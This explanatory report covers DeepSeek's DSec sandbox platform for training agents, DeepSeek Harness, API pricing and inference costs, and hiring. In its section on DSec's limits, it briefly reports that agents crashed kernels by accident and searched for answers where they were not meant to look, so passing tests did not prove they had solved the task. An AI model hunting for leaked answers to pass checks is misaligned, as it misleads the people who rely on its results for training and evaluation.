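The September paper also describes a service that checks permissions and a placement engine that chooses a machine for each new sandbox. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a later model, DeepSeek wrote this engine itself instead of using standard software such as Kubernetes. Several copies of the engine run at once and independently. Each copy rules out unsuitable machines, picks a few of the rest at random and sends the sandbox to the least busy of those.

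Choosing the least busy of all the machines would work badly in a burst of requests, because Watcher's figures are always slightly out of date. If 5,000 requests arrived before the next update, all 5,000 sandboxes would go to the same machine. If the engine instead picked two of 160 machines at random for each request and chose the less busy one, the least busy machine overall would appear in one comparison in 80 and receive about 63 of the 5,000 sandboxes.

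Each copy of the engine also adds its own recent choices to Watcher's figures. Some choices will still be poor, so Edge refuses a sandbox if its machine is too full, and the engine then tries another machine.

DSec runs on top of 3FS, the Fire-Flyer File System, which DeepSeek already used for training models. 3FS is a distributed file system: it spreads files over many storage servers but looks like one large disk to every machine that uses it. Each storage server holds 300 TB on 20 solid-state drives, and tens of these servers supply disk images to clusters with hundreds of thousands of processor cores.

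3FS is fast when a program reads or writes a long stretch of data, but slow when it makes many small, scattered requests. DeepSeek therefore designed the sandboxes' disks to limit small requests to 3FS. Whatever an agent writes stays on the local machine, and DSec reads from 3FS in large pieces. Where possible, DSec also keeps the list of file names and locations on the local machine, because searching it takes many small reads.

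### Containers and virtual machines

A container and a virtual machine both give a program what looks like its own computer. The main difference is that containers on one machine share its operating system's kernel, while each virtual machine has its own. Sharing a kernel lets containers start quickly and use little extra memory, but if a command crashes the kernel, every container that shares it stops. A kernel crash in a virtual machine normally affects only that virtual machine, but the extra kernel uses memory and takes time to start.

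No single choice suits all tasks, so DSec offers four kinds of environment through one Python library, called libdsec.

| Kind | How it works | Typical tasks | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function call | Runs a short job in a container that is already running | Programming-contest problems, compiling code | Weakest isolation, and nothing carries over to the next job |
| Container | Gives each task its own container | Repairing software, using tools | Shares a kernel with other containers |
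| Lightweight virtual machine (microVM) | Gives each task its own Linux kernel | Security exercises, computer use | Slower start and more memory than a container |
| Full virtual machine | Runs a complete operating system, such as Android | Phone apps, programs with demanding graphics | Highest use of resources |

MicroVMs provide stronger isolation than containers, but fewer fit on one machine. Huang and colleagues reported stable operation with at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. Function calls use even fewer resources than containers, because a few permanent containers can handle many short jobs.

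DSec combines the two techniques. Its containers run inside larger virtual machines, so a kernel crash should stop one group of containers and leave the physical machine running. The grouping also helps performance, because containers that share a kernel must take turns using some of its internal records, and the wait grows with each container. DeepSeek gives each large virtual machine its own section of the processor and memory, which spreads the containers over several kernels. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* credits this arrangement with raising the number of containers per machine from about 1,000 to more than 2,500 before tasks measurably slowed down.

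*DeepSeek-V4* describes switching between the four kinds of sandbox as a change to one parameter, and Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a summary on the model-sharing site, concluded that training software would not need rewriting. According to DeepSeek's September paper, however, the commands for starting and using a sandbox are similar, but the four kinds differ in their file systems and operating-system features, so a researcher still has to choose one that can run the task.

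### One rollout from request to deletion

Suppose DeepSeek is training a model on the online shop that charges twice for shipping, and each rollout uses a container. Through libdsec, the training software might request four processor cores, 4 GB of memory and access to the public collection of Python packages. It also sets a time limit, so DSec removes the container after five minutes without use.

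The permission service approves the request, and the placement engine picks a machine. Apiserver then passes the request to Edge on that machine. Edge checks that there is room, prepares the disk, applies the network rules and starts the container.

The disk has three read-only layers. The bottom layer is the base image, with Linux and Python. The middle layer is the workspace, which contains the shop's program and the libraries it depends on. The top layer is a toolkit such as DeepSeek Harness. Linux can combine the layers into what looks like one set of folders. If two layers contain a file with the same name and location, the agent sees the one from the higher layer.

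Edge adds an empty writable layer above the other three. When the agent corrects the shipping charge, the new version of the file goes into this layer and the original stays unchanged. A thousand rollouts on the same bug can therefore share the lower layers without overwriting each other's work.

Layers also greatly reduce the work of updating. If DeepSeek packed each combination of workspace and toolkits into its own image, an update to *k* toolkits could require up to *k* × *N* rebuilds, where *N* is the number of workspaces. A new version of DeepSeek Harness could then require rebuilding over 100,000 images, instead of the one that DeepSeek rebuilds with separate layers.

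The read-only layers are on 3FS, and the container fetches the contents of a file only when a program opens it, so Edge does not copy the layers in full before the container starts. This works because DeepSeek stores the layers in EROFS, a compressed read-only format that lets Linux unpack part of a file without unpacking the rest. Fetching files on demand saves a lot of copying because agents use little of what is on their disks. In a sample of container images, programs read between 4.2% of the data, for JavaScript projects, and 13.3%, for Go projects. The JavaScript images were 9.6 GB, so a rollout needed only about 400 MB.

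The agent now searches the shop's files, runs a test order with two items and edits the faulty line. A small program inside the sandbox carries out each command and returns the output. A second container, the worker, manages the rollout. It records the agent's steps in a standard format and communicates with the training software. The same worker can therefore manage a rollout in DeepSeek Harness or in another company's harness.

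When the agent finishes, the tests run and the training software receives the result. The training software then stops the sandbox, and Edge frees the memory and disk space. If the agent has broken its own environment, DeepSeek counts the rollout as a failure and the training software receives a signal about the damage.

DSec can save the changes on a sandbox's disk as a snapshot and later start new sandboxes from it. DeepSeek uses this to let agents build training environments for other agents. One agent might install everything the shop's program needs and check that it runs, and thousands of rollouts then start from its snapshot. Before DSec saves the snapshot, the software clears out leftover data that could contain the answer.

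Snapshots also let a rollout branch, according to QbitAI (量子位)'s *DeepSeek扩招！弹性计算团队大量HC，尤其需要资深工程师*, an article about another call for engineers about three weeks after the September advertisement. An agent that has taken 40 steps might have three promising ways to continue, each ten steps long. Starting all three from a snapshot takes 70 steps in total, while three separate rollouts would take 150.

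### How work resumes after an interruption

DeepSeek's GPUs are in such demand that the scheduling software can reassign them from any job to a more urgent one at any moment. An agent halfway through the shop repair then has no model to choose its next step, but its sandbox survives because DSec runs on separate machines.

Until V4.1, the program that ran the agent's steps was on the GPU machines and was lost when the job stopped. DSec kept a log of every command and its result. After an interruption, the software used the log to return the agent to where it had been, reusing the recorded results instead of running the commands again. If a command had placed a test order, running it again would have placed a second one.

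For V4.1, DeepSeek moved that program onto DSec as well. Together, the sandbox and the worker container now hold the complete state of the rollout, so the training job only has to reconnect when it gets its GPUs back. The training software no longer contains recovery code, which was a source of errors.

A long interruption could leave thousands of idle sandboxes occupying memory, so the training software has DSec pause them. For a container, Edge freezes the running programs and moves much of their memory to disk. For a microVM, DSec saves the memory in a snapshot and shuts the machine down. Both kinds of sandbox resume automatically at the next command.

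The model's half-written reply also needs protection from interruptions. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a log that records each token as soon as the model produces it, so the model can continue from the last one. Restarting the reply would waste work and distort the training. If there were a 10% chance of an interruption in any given minute, a reply that takes five minutes would have about a 59% chance (0.9^5) of finishing undisturbed, while one that takes 30 minutes would have about a 4% chance. Short replies would be overrepresented among the finished ones, so the model would learn to write shorter replies even if they weren't better.

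### How many sandboxes run at once?

DeepSeek's figures for the size of DSec seem to conflict. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, one cluster manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. The job advertisement, as Liu Xiaojie reported it, describes DSec as hosting 成千上万 (literally "thousands upon thousands") of sandboxes. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* puts demand during V4.1's training at millions of sandboxes.

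The advertisement's 成千上万 is a set phrase for a very large number, not a measurement, so it doesn't contradict the other figures.

DeepSeek divides its machines into groups called scale units, partly so that a fault in one experiment cannot spread to all the others. One unit described in the September paper has nearly 160 machines, with 30,000 processor cores and about 250 TB of memory, and held roughly 380,000 sandboxes at its busiest. This matches the "hundreds of thousands" that *DeepSeek-V4* reports for a cluster, if a cluster is about the size of a scale unit. QbitAI reported that DeepSeek runs several units, which can hold millions of sandboxes together. Two million would take six units of this size, but DeepSeek has not published how many it has.

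The figure of 380,000 sandboxes is plausible given the hardware. That would be about 2,400 per machine, which is below the highest densities that DeepSeek reports. About 13 sandboxes would share each core. If each had requested four cores, as in the example of the shop, the total requested would be about 51 times the number of cores DSec has. QbitAI gave the actual ratio as more than 50. This works because so few sandboxes are busy at once. Each sandbox would have about 660 MB of memory, much less than the 4 GB in the example, so DSec must rely on most sandboxes not using all the memory they request.

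When a unit is more than 80% full, DSec sends some new sandboxes to rented machines in the cloud. Only containers whose disk images DeepSeek has already copied there can run on these machines. The copies take up 30 TB and cover the files that 70% of container tasks use. In one unit, 200 rented virtual machines handle about 30% of the excess demand at peak times.

### What DeepSeek measured

Huang and colleagues tested five of DSec's techniques on ten machines separate from the production system. They used real training and testing tasks, such as software repairs and security exercises.

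| Technique | Workload | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching image data on demand | 8,192 containers started in a burst | Over 60 minutes; more than 1,600 GB written to disk per machine | About 35 minutes; about 700 GB |
| Mounting workspaces and toolkits as layers | Recorded agent commands, replayed in each sandbox | 79 minutes, with each sandbox unpacking its own archive | 45 minutes |
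| Sharing file data between microVMs | Agent training | Peak memory use as the baseline | 40.2% lower peak |
| Reclaiming idle memory from microVMs | Agent training | Total memory use over time as the baseline | 21.2% lower total |
| Protecting urgent tasks from background work | A chess program, with background tasks using half of the machine's processor capacity | Each step took 45.2% longer than on a quiet machine | 17.3% longer |

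In the first test, the baseline was a system that downloads every image in full before starting a container. That baseline is easy to beat, and Huang and colleagues did not time DSec against other existing on-demand loading systems. The comparison with machines that already had all the images on their own disks is more informative. Like DSec, those machines took about 35 minutes, so faster image loading could have saved little more time.

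Each container in this test had about as much memory as one in a full production unit, which makes the result more convincing. But ten machines put much less load on 3FS than 160 do, so the test doesn't establish whether on-demand loading would still match local disks at that scale.

The layer test may overstate the benefit in normal training. Huang and colleagues replayed a recording of the model's commands instead of running the model, so that both runs would do exactly the same work. If the recording left out the time the model takes to generate commands, normal training would add that time to both totals. With an extra hour, for example, the job would take 105 minutes with layers and 139 without, so layers would make it about 1.3 times as fast instead of nearly 1.8 times.

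The first of the two memory techniques lets microVMs that read the same file share one copy in memory, instead of each keeping its own. The second finds data that a microVM has not used for a while and returns the space to the physical machine. Using both gave the lowest memory use. Sharing raised peak processor use from 26.5% to 41.4%, so DeepSeek suggests leaving it out where processor time is scarce.

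In the chess test, giving the chess program priority alone improved its speed by at most 3.4%. A modern processor core can run two streams of work at once, and background work in the second stream slows the first one whatever its priority. DSec therefore also stops unrelated background tasks from using the same core at the same time. The remaining delay of 17.3% comes mainly from hardware that the chess program and background tasks still share, such as the connection to memory, and from processors lowering their clock speed when many cores are busy.

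All these tests cover DSec's speed and efficiency. Huang and colleagues did not measure pausing, recovery after an interruption or the security controls.

### Known limits and the work ahead

Of DSec's limits, DeepSeek discusses isolation most openly. Agents have damaged their environments through ordinary mistakes. One searched every file it could reach, which triggered a kernel bug and crashed the kernel. Another ran a command that prints text endlessly, and the saved output grew to tens of gigabytes. Agents have also looked for answers in places they were not meant to look, so passing the final test does not prove that an agent solved the problem.

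DSec limits which files, internal connections and network addresses each sandbox can use. The limits on files and internal connections hold even if an agent has administrator rights inside the sandbox. Huang and colleagues described these controls as a partial solution. The controls do not generally protect against destructive behaviour such as triggering a kernel bug, and DeepSeek expects to keep strengthening them as its models become more capable.

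DeepSeek's job advertisement lists the layers of DSec that the company plans to change, in a sentence that Long and Mengchen both quoted. DeepSeek did not say what is wrong with each layer, but the technical reports describe difficulties that fit most of them.

| Layer in the advertisement | Difficulty in the technical reports |
|---|---|
| Operating system | One kernel crash stops many containers, and background work still slows urgent tasks |
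| Virtual machines | MicroVMs start more slowly than containers and tend to hold on to memory they no longer need |
| Networks | Access rules have to suit each task and may change between its stages |
| Storage | 3FS handles small reads poorly, and microVMs cannot keep all of their file information on the local machine |
| Scheduling | Load figures are out of date in a burst, and keeping users apart leaves less room on each machine |
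| Control services that manage the platform | An outage can make agents fail tasks they would have solved, which corrupts the scores used in training |

DeepSeek already has a partial remedy for each of these, so the new engineers would be improving a working system. The match is also only likely, because the company may have other problems it has not published.

Storage could become the most pressing problem. QbitAI reported that DeepSeek wants to increase the number and variety of its agent environments hundreds or even thousands of times over. The disk images in use during one week of early 2026 took up about 134 TB. A hundred times as many images of the same average size would need over 13,000 TB, enough to fill about 45 of today's storage servers without any backup copies.

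## What does DeepSeek sell, and what does it cost to serve?

DeepSeek earns no money directly from DSec, which it uses to train and test its own models. Customers pay to use those models through the API, but the chatbot on the company's website and app is free. Answering free and paid questions takes the same kind of machines, so paying customers and investors have to cover the cost of both.

### A quick succession of models

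DeepSeek replaced its main models within days of advertising the jobs. According to its *Change Log* (2026), DeepSeek released the full version of V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, on 31 July. It released the full V4-Pro on 13 August and let chatbot users try it free in an "Expert Mode". On 8 September, as news of the openings spread, it began a limited-time test of V4.1-Flash, which Baijing Lab described as an intermediate version with a new structure.

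V4.1-Flash went on general release two days later and replaced V4-Flash. DeepSeek said in the launch announcement that from 14 September it would also send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro was ready. It had not listed a V4.1-Pro release by mid-November. On 17 October, DeepSeek released an updated V4.1-Flash, which took over on the website, the app and the API. An engineer who applied in September would probably have started after DeepSeek had replaced both V4 models.

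DeepSeek has also expanded its range of paid services. In October, it opened its search engine to other companies' software at $0.75 per 1,000 calls. On 13 November, it began selling most of the chatbot's other functions, including reading files and links, checking for unsafe content, and turning speech into text. A developer can now rebuild the whole chatbot inside another product. DeepSeek's engineers have to keep each function running and bill for it correctly.

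### DeepSeek Harness

Harness is free, and its source code is public under the MIT licence, which lets anyone change it and use it commercially. DeepSeek earns money when Harness sends requests to DeepSeek's API, but users can also connect Harness to other companies' models.

A user can give Harness a software project folder and leave the agent to change and test the code, as Yang Liang explained in *DeepSeek正式开源Harness* (2026).

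Harness stands out because DeepSeek built everything except a small core program, Cordis, as a plugin. The plugins include the connection to the model, the sandbox, the user interface and the loop that controls when to call the model again. Cordis loads and removes plugins and tracks which ones depend on others. A bank with its own secure sandbox could install that sandbox as a plugin and leave the rest of Harness unchanged.

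Harness also logs everything the model receives and does, and never alters earlier entries. If an agent fixes the online shop's shipping charge but then breaks its discounts, a developer can find the step where the work went wrong and start a new branch from the step before.

The developer preview came with four modes. Standard mode offers the full set of tools. In code mode, the model writes a short program that calls several tools, so checking 50 files might take one request instead of 50. Minimal mode has only a command line and a file editor, and DeepSeek used it to test V4-Flash in July, before Harness was public. Creator mode is for building and testing new plugins.

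The technology outlet Jiqizhixin, which had access before the release, published one of the most favourable early reviews. *刚刚，DeepSeek Harness震撼开源* (机器之心, 2026) reported that Harness with V4-Flash built a playable zombie shooting game in a little over 30 minutes without help. The reviewers also asked for a 3D animation of a famous scene from a Chinese television series and preferred the result to one from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running a much larger model. They gave Harness much of the credit. But each agent made only one attempt, and they used different models as well as different harnesses, so the test can't show whether the model or the harness was responsible for the better result.

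Baijing Lab reported that some developers found Harness too similar to Pi, another coding agent, while others thought it had great potential. DeepSeek warned that early updates might break existing plugins and settings. Jiqizhixin counted over 230 packages in the source code, which makes such problems more likely.

DeepSeek has since aimed Harness at a wider public, with a preview for Mac and Windows that can also edit documents, analyse spreadsheets and run tasks on a schedule. TechNode's *DeepSeek team open-sources proactive coding agent research prototype* (2026) covered an experimental offshoot, dsh-superagent, that picks up requests from the code-hosting site GitHub and, optionally, the workplace app Feishu. On 5 November, Yicai reported DeepSeek's announcement that Harness had 1.54 million daily users and consumed 92 trillion tokens a day. That is about 60 million tokens per user each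 day, far more than anyone could read, so most of it must be text that agents repeatedly send to the model.

### Learning from real work

Harness could also supply DeepSeek with training data. A start-up founder told Baijing Lab that real records of agents' steps, tool calls, test results and users' corrections may become an important source of data for making models better at coding.

The corrections are particularly valuable because they can supply rules that the tests left out. Suppose an agent removes the shop's second shipping charge and passes every test, but the owner then edits the repair because orders that ship from two warehouses should be charged shipping twice.

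Such records may also contain passwords or customers' addresses, and a bad repair will look like a success if the user accepted it without checking. DeepSeek would need the user's permission and would have to filter the records carefully. The log is on the user's computer, but anyone who uses a DeepSeek model sends the company much of the same text with each request. The founder was describing what a model company could do, which isn't evidence that DeepSeek does it.

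A related idea in the same article, that companies will train models to suit a particular harness, has firmer evidence. DeepSeek announced that it had optimised the October version of V4.1-Flash for DeepSeek Harness and other tools.

### The price rise of August and the cut of September

DeepSeek charges different rates for three kinds of token. Output tokens, which the model writes, cost the most. New input tokens cost less, and cached input tokens, which the model has already processed in an earlier request, cost very little.

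The new prices took effect on 17 August, and DeepSeek began charging twice as much at peak times as off-peak. Peak hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. Beijing time, Monday to Friday, or 35 of the week's 168 hours. The table combines DeepSeek's old advertised API prices with those on its *Models & Pricing* page after the rise. The V4.1-Flash prices come from Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (2026), an article for the technology site VentureBeat.

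The last column gives the cost of an imaginary repair to the shop's software. The agent takes 40 steps, and each adds 2,000 tokens to the record. Because the harness sends the whole record at every step, the model receives 1.64 million tokens of input, of which only 80,000 are new. The model writes 20,000 tokens of output.

| Model and period | Cached input ($ per million tokens) | New input ($ per million) | Output ($ per million) | Example repair (cents) |
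|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, before 17 August | 0.0028 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 2.1 |
| V4-Flash, after the rise, off-peak | 0.007 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 4.2 |
| V4-Flash, after the rise, peak | 0.014 | 0.44 | 1.32 | 8.3 |
| V4-Pro, before 17 August | 0.003625 | 0.435 | 0.87 | 5.8 |
| V4-Pro, after the rise, off-peak | 0.022 | 0.66 | 1.98 | 12.7 |
| V4-Pro, after the rise, peak | 0.044 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 25.3 |
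| V4.1-Flash, from 10 September, off-peak | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| V4.1-Flash, from 10 September, peak | 0.006 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 5.7 |

Press reports of the price rise differ because they cite different entries in DeepSeek's price list. Liu Xiaojie's *DeepSeek不再白菜价？API最高涨11倍* (2026) gives the largest figure, an increase of 11 times, in its title. That figure applies only to V4-Pro's cached input at peak times, which went from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan per million tokens. Caixin's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro正式版上线 调用价格大幅上涨* (2026) gave the same rise as 1,100% and put the maximum for V4-Flash at 400%. Rai's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026) reported an increase from $0.28 to $1.32, which matches V4-Flash's output at peak times.

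The example repair with V4-Pro became about 4.4 times as expensive at peak times and 2.2 times as expensive off-peak. No customer's whole bill rose twelvefold, but the increases still annoyed developers. One told Liu that V4-Pro's price was now level with similar models and that it was no longer good value.

The rise was also short-lived for V4-Pro customers. Four weeks later, DeepSeek moved them to V4.1-Flash, which does the example repair at peak times for about what V4-Pro had cost before August. But V4-Flash customers now pay about 2.7 times their old price for the repair at peak times and a third more off-peak.

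### The cost of a million tokens

Prices show what customers pay and not what DeepSeek spends, which the company has not published. The basic calculation is simple, though:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the machine ÷ millions of tokens it produces per hour

Suppose a machine with eight chips costs $16 an hour, including power, and produces 20,000 tokens a second. It produces 72 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost 16 ÷ 72, or about $0.22. If better software doubles the output of the same machine, the cost falls to about $0.11.

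The largest gains come from **batching**, which means working on many requests at once. To produce one token, the chips have to read a large part of the model from memory, which takes most of the time, but they can use the same read for many requests. If a step takes 20 milliseconds for a single request, the machine produces 50 tokens a second, and a million tokens would cost about $89. If it handles 256 requests together and each step takes 40 milliseconds, it produces 6,400 tokens a second, and the cost falls to about $0.69. Each user then gets 25 tokens a second instead of 50. Memory limits the batch size because the machine has to keep intermediate results for every request.

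DeepSeek keeps those intermediate results for later requests, which is called **caching**. *DeepSeek-V4* describes how the company stores them on disk and reuses them when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. Agents benefit most because their requests repeat nearly everything that came before. In the example repair, 95% of the input is cached.

A small drop in this share adds a lot of processing. DeepSeek's recent figure for live traffic is 97.2%, which leaves 2.8% of the input to process in full. If the share fell to 90%, the machines would have to process more than three times as much input in full. Lost caches could therefore overload a service that had been running with capacity to spare, which is one of the explanations outsiders offered for October's long outage.

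Storing the results costs money too. DeepSeek reported that V4.1-Flash's cache needs a quarter of the fast memory and an eighth of the disk space that the previous generation needed. The smaller cache probably helped DeepSeek cut the price of cached input so sharply.

**Idle capacity**, by contrast, raises the cost per token, since a machine costs $16 an hour whether or not anyone uses it. DeepSeek has to own or rent enough machines for the busiest hours. If they were full during the 35 peak hours and 30% busy for the rest of the week, average use would be 45%, and a million tokens would cost about $0.50 instead of $0.22. Cheap off-peak rates encourage customers to move work that can wait. If that raised use in the quiet hours to 50%, the cost would fall to about $0.37.

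### What DeepInfer contributes

DeepSeek runs its own services on DeepInfer, an inference framework, which is software that runs models on chips. DeepSeek made it open source on 20 October. Ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek开源推理框架DeepInfer* (2026) reported DeepSeek's explanation that a framework's efficiency directly determines an AI service's computing cost and electricity use. In the formula, DeepInfer raises the number of tokens without changing the hourly cost.

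One of its techniques is speculative decoding. A quick method guesses the next few tokens, and the full model checks all the guesses in one step. If two guesses are right on average, each step yields three tokens, the two guesses plus one from the model itself. DeepInfer can also divide a model among many machines, which a model with 552 billion parameters, such as V4.1-Flash, needs. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.)

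DeepInfer runs on chips from both Nvidia and its Chinese rival Huawei. On 1 December, DeepSeek added the code it uses on Huawei's Ascend chips, along with some figures from live traffic. Requests averaged 98,000 input tokens, according to DeepSeek's post, which the financial site JRJ reprinted as *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026). Half of the requests received their first token within 277 milliseconds, and each reply then arrived at 138 tokens a second.

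*DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), explains some of the methods. Chips often sit idle for a moment while an ordinary processor prepares their next batch, so DeepInfer prepares it while they are still working on the current one. But Zhong Xinlong of the CCID research institute told the newspaper that DeepSeek had not released parts of the system that shares caches between machines and balances the load among them. Other companies therefore cannot match DeepSeek's costs just by downloading the code.

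DeepSeek also reported that each Ascend chip earns the equivalent of 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, or about $17 at the exchange rate implied by its price lists. It did not give the chip's cost, but if that were close to the $2 an hour in the example above, the margin would be very large. The revenue figure appears to value traffic at list prices, which would overstate income if some of that traffic came from the free chatbot.

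### An unconfirmed $500 million

The only public figure for DeepSeek's total revenue is a rumoured $500 million in annual recurring revenue. Liu Xiaojie mentioned reports of it in the article on the 150 openings and noted that DeepSeek had not responded to them. Annual recurring revenue usually means revenue from subscriptions and regular usage in a recent month, multiplied by 12. The rumoured figure would therefore mean about $42 million a month, which DeepSeek may have earned only once or twice.

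The Harness figures allow a rough check of the rumoured $500 million. If all 92 trillion daily tokens were V4.1-Flash input at off-peak prices, with 97.2% of them cached, they would bring in about $650,000 a day, or $240 million a year. If 1% were output instead, the total would be about $440 million a year. This calculation can't confirm the rumour, because some Harness users connect other models, and the rumour is two months older than the Harness figures and predates the price cut. But it makes revenue of that order believable.

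### Do costs climb exponentially?

Tao's article in the Global Times says that inference costs climb "exponentially" with user numbers. Taken literally, this would mean that costs multiply by the same factor each time a fixed number of users is added. If 10 million more users doubled DeepSeek's costs, 100 million more would multiply them by 1,024. Nothing about how inference works would produce such growth.

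The cost of serving is the number of users times the tokens per user times the cost per token. If the number of users doubles and the other two stay the same, the cost doubles. Cost grows faster than the number of users only if new users use more tokens than existing ones or make each token more expensive to serve.

Tokens per user have very likely risen because agents use so many more than chatbots, and this would happen even if the number of users stayed constant. The amount of computation also depends on the length of each request. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that with the standard method, the work of relating each token to all the others grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples this work. That growth is far from exponential, and DeepSeek has reduced the computation needed. At a length of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that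 V3.2, an older model, needed.

DeepSeek's cost per token could rise with the number of users if it ran short of machines and had to rent more at higher prices. The growing complexity that Cui described would also increase spending on engineers. But more users make it easier to fill large batches and spread the cost of developing the software over more tokens.

The August price rise could support the newspaper's account, but it could also mean that DeepSeek had been charging too little or had more demand than its machines could serve. In September, DeepSeek cut its prices and wrote that V4.1-Flash "lets us serve more users at a lower cost". The lower cost is credible because V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters per input token and 16 billion per output token, while V4-Pro used 49 billion for either. V4.1-Flash therefore needs roughly a sixth of V4-Pro's computation per input token and a third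 per output token.

A proper test would need DeepSeek's inference spending at several user counts, with the same model and the same kind of work. The company has published no such figures. Its total inference bill may well have risen steeply in 2026 as the use of agents spread, even as each token became cheaper to serve.

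## How large is DeepSeek, and how fast is it growing?

Filling the 150 openings would greatly enlarge DeepSeek, which probably had between 200 and 500 employees when it advertised them. The range is wide because the company does not disclose its staff numbers, as Dmytro Syzov (2026) noted in *DeepSeek планує подвоїти штат співробітників*, a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report.

The oldest and best-sourced figure comes from Liang, who said in early 2025 that DeepSeek had 160 people, according to Yicai Global. *500亿融资刚到账，梁文锋就要干掉DeepSeek的“杀手锏”* (TMTPost 钛媒体, 2026) cites a Financial Times figure of about 160 from March 2025, which may come from the same statement.

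Later figures come from unnamed people or from counts of something other than employees. LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), an English summary of a Chinese article from about March 2026, put the whole organisation at about 200 people. In June, a person close to DeepSeek told Jiang Fan that the staff had never exceeded 200. But KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures* said the V4 technical report named nearly 300 contributors. In September, Mengchen wrote in the QbitAI article on the 150 jobs that DeepSeek had only 300 to 500 people in total, but gave no source.

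| Date | Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 160 | The company, according to Liang | Yicai Global |
| March 2025 | About 160 | The company, according to the Financial Times | TMTPost |
| About March 2026 | About 200 | The company, including a research team of over 100 | LabIndex |
| April 2026 | Nearly 300 | Contributors to V4, including ten former employees | KrASIA |
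| June 2026 | Never above 200 | The company, according to a person close to it | Jiang |
| September 2026 | 300 to 500 | The company, according to an estimate without a source | Mengchen |

### Why the counts disagree

The V4 list is hard to reconcile with a staff of 200. Even without the ten former employees, it has well over 200 names, and it may leave out staff such as lawyers and accountants who did not work on the model. Both figures can be right only if many of the contributors were not regular employees. Interns could explain much of the gap, since DeepSeek used to recruit mainly new graduates and interns, according to LabIndex. Some contributors may also have worked for High-Flyer or outside partners.

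Author lists also show that many new people had joined the work before the June recruitment drive. In *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Hoover Institution, June 2026), Johnston and Zegart counted 356 authors on DeepSeek's seven main papers. A year earlier, they had counted 223 on the first five. They had since tightened their rules for including authors, so the two newest papers must have added at least 133 names. The total includes people who have left, so it is not a headcount. Only 31 people are listed on all seven papers.

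The September estimate could also reflect real growth over the summer. DeepSeek would have had to add about nine people a week to grow from 200 people on 25 June to 300 on 8 September, or 28 a week to reach 500. According to the company figures in the table, it had gained no more than about 40 people in the previous year and a half. A figure near 300 therefore seems more likely than one near 500, especially if it includes interns.

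### What 150 engineers would add

The next table shows how much the company's size matters. It assumes that DeepSeek fills all 150 positions with outside hires and that nobody leaves. The last two columns give the net increase DeepSeek would need from 8 September to reach a reported target of 1,000 people by the end of 2026.

| Staff in early September | 150 as a share of staff | Staff after 150 hires | Increase needed to reach 1,000 | Increase per week to 31 December |
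|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 75% | 350 | 800 | 49 |
| 300 | 50% | 450 | 700 | 43 |
| 500 | 30% | 650 | 500 | 31 |

Long Yue's estimate that the openings could enlarge the team by a third or more implies a staff of 450 or fewer.

Even the lowest share, 30%, is a lot for a single type of work. The 150 new engineers could outnumber the whole research team, which LabIndex put at a little over 100 people in March. That team had three main groups of a few dozen each, working on model design, infrastructure and data.

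### The June recruitment drive

DeepSeek announced on 25 June that every department would at least double in size. If the company had 200 people in June, it would grow to at least 400. The press reports give no deadline.

The June notice listed 33 jobs in seven areas. The examples in the table come from *DeepSeek on hiring spree* (Jiang, TMTPost and Xu, 2026), a South China Morning Post article. The last column compares each area with the September advertisement.

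| Area in June | Examples | Similar work in September |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack development and algorithms | Server-side developers, engineers for training data, AI search engineers | Server-side development and data engineering |
| Core AI systems | Engineers for supercomputing clusters, compilers, training software and storage | Low-level tuning of DSec |
| Operations and maintenance | Engineers who keep computing clusters fast and reliable | Tools for monitoring and automatic maintenance |
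| Product | Product managers and product operations staff | None |
| Model data strategy | Specialists in medicine, law and less common languages | None |
| Deep learning research | Researchers on new kinds of model and training | None |
| Corporate functions | Human resources, legal, finance, purchasing and administration | None |

Caixin (财新网)'s *DeepSeek计划所有部门的规模扩大1倍 融资后大举招聘* (2026) named only six of the areas and left out deep learning research. Its list seems incomplete, because Xu, AsiaOne and Yicai Global all included that area. Jiang also described an opening for a "Frontier" researcher to study self-improving models and continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its initial training.

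Another job required no particular field of study. DeepSeek wanted people with extraordinary ability in any area and offered to match them to a research or engineering team. Having started a business was a plus. Every job in the June notice was open to interns, while the September advertisement was mainly for experienced engineers.

Liu Xiaojie concluded that the June and September hiring rounds had different priorities. The advertisements did differ in this way, but September's does not show that DeepSeek had stopped looking for researchers. Cui was recruiting for specific engineering work, and the research jobs from June may have stayed open.

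Baijing Lab reported on 8 September that DeepSeek was also prioritising hiring for post-training. After a model has learned from a large collection of text, post-training makes it better at particular kinds of task. According to the article, Liang had previously thought this was a job for large technology companies. That is surprising, because DeepSeek had made R1 by post-training V3. Perhaps DeepSeek did some post-training but invested less in it than its rivals.

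### The 1,000-person target

Baijing Lab states in its article's headline that DeepSeek will grow to 1,000 people in 2026. Its only source for this is an unnamed investor at a leading investment firm, who said this was the company's target for the year. An investor may well have heard about such a plan, but DeepSeek has not confirmed it.

How well the target fits the June notice depends on how many people DeepSeek already had. Growing to 1,000 would be the doubling it had announced if it had 500 people, but a fivefold increase if it had 200. The investor may also have been counting interns, or approved positions that DeepSeek had not yet filled.

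The main reason to doubt that DeepSeek will reach 1,000 people this year is how fast it would have to hire. Even starting from 500, it would need to add 31 people a week and replace everyone who leaves. If one applicant in ten is hired and every applicant has three interviews, 31 hires would take 930 interviews a week. That is a lot for a few hundred people who also have to build models. In June, Cui was already interviewing every day for a single team.

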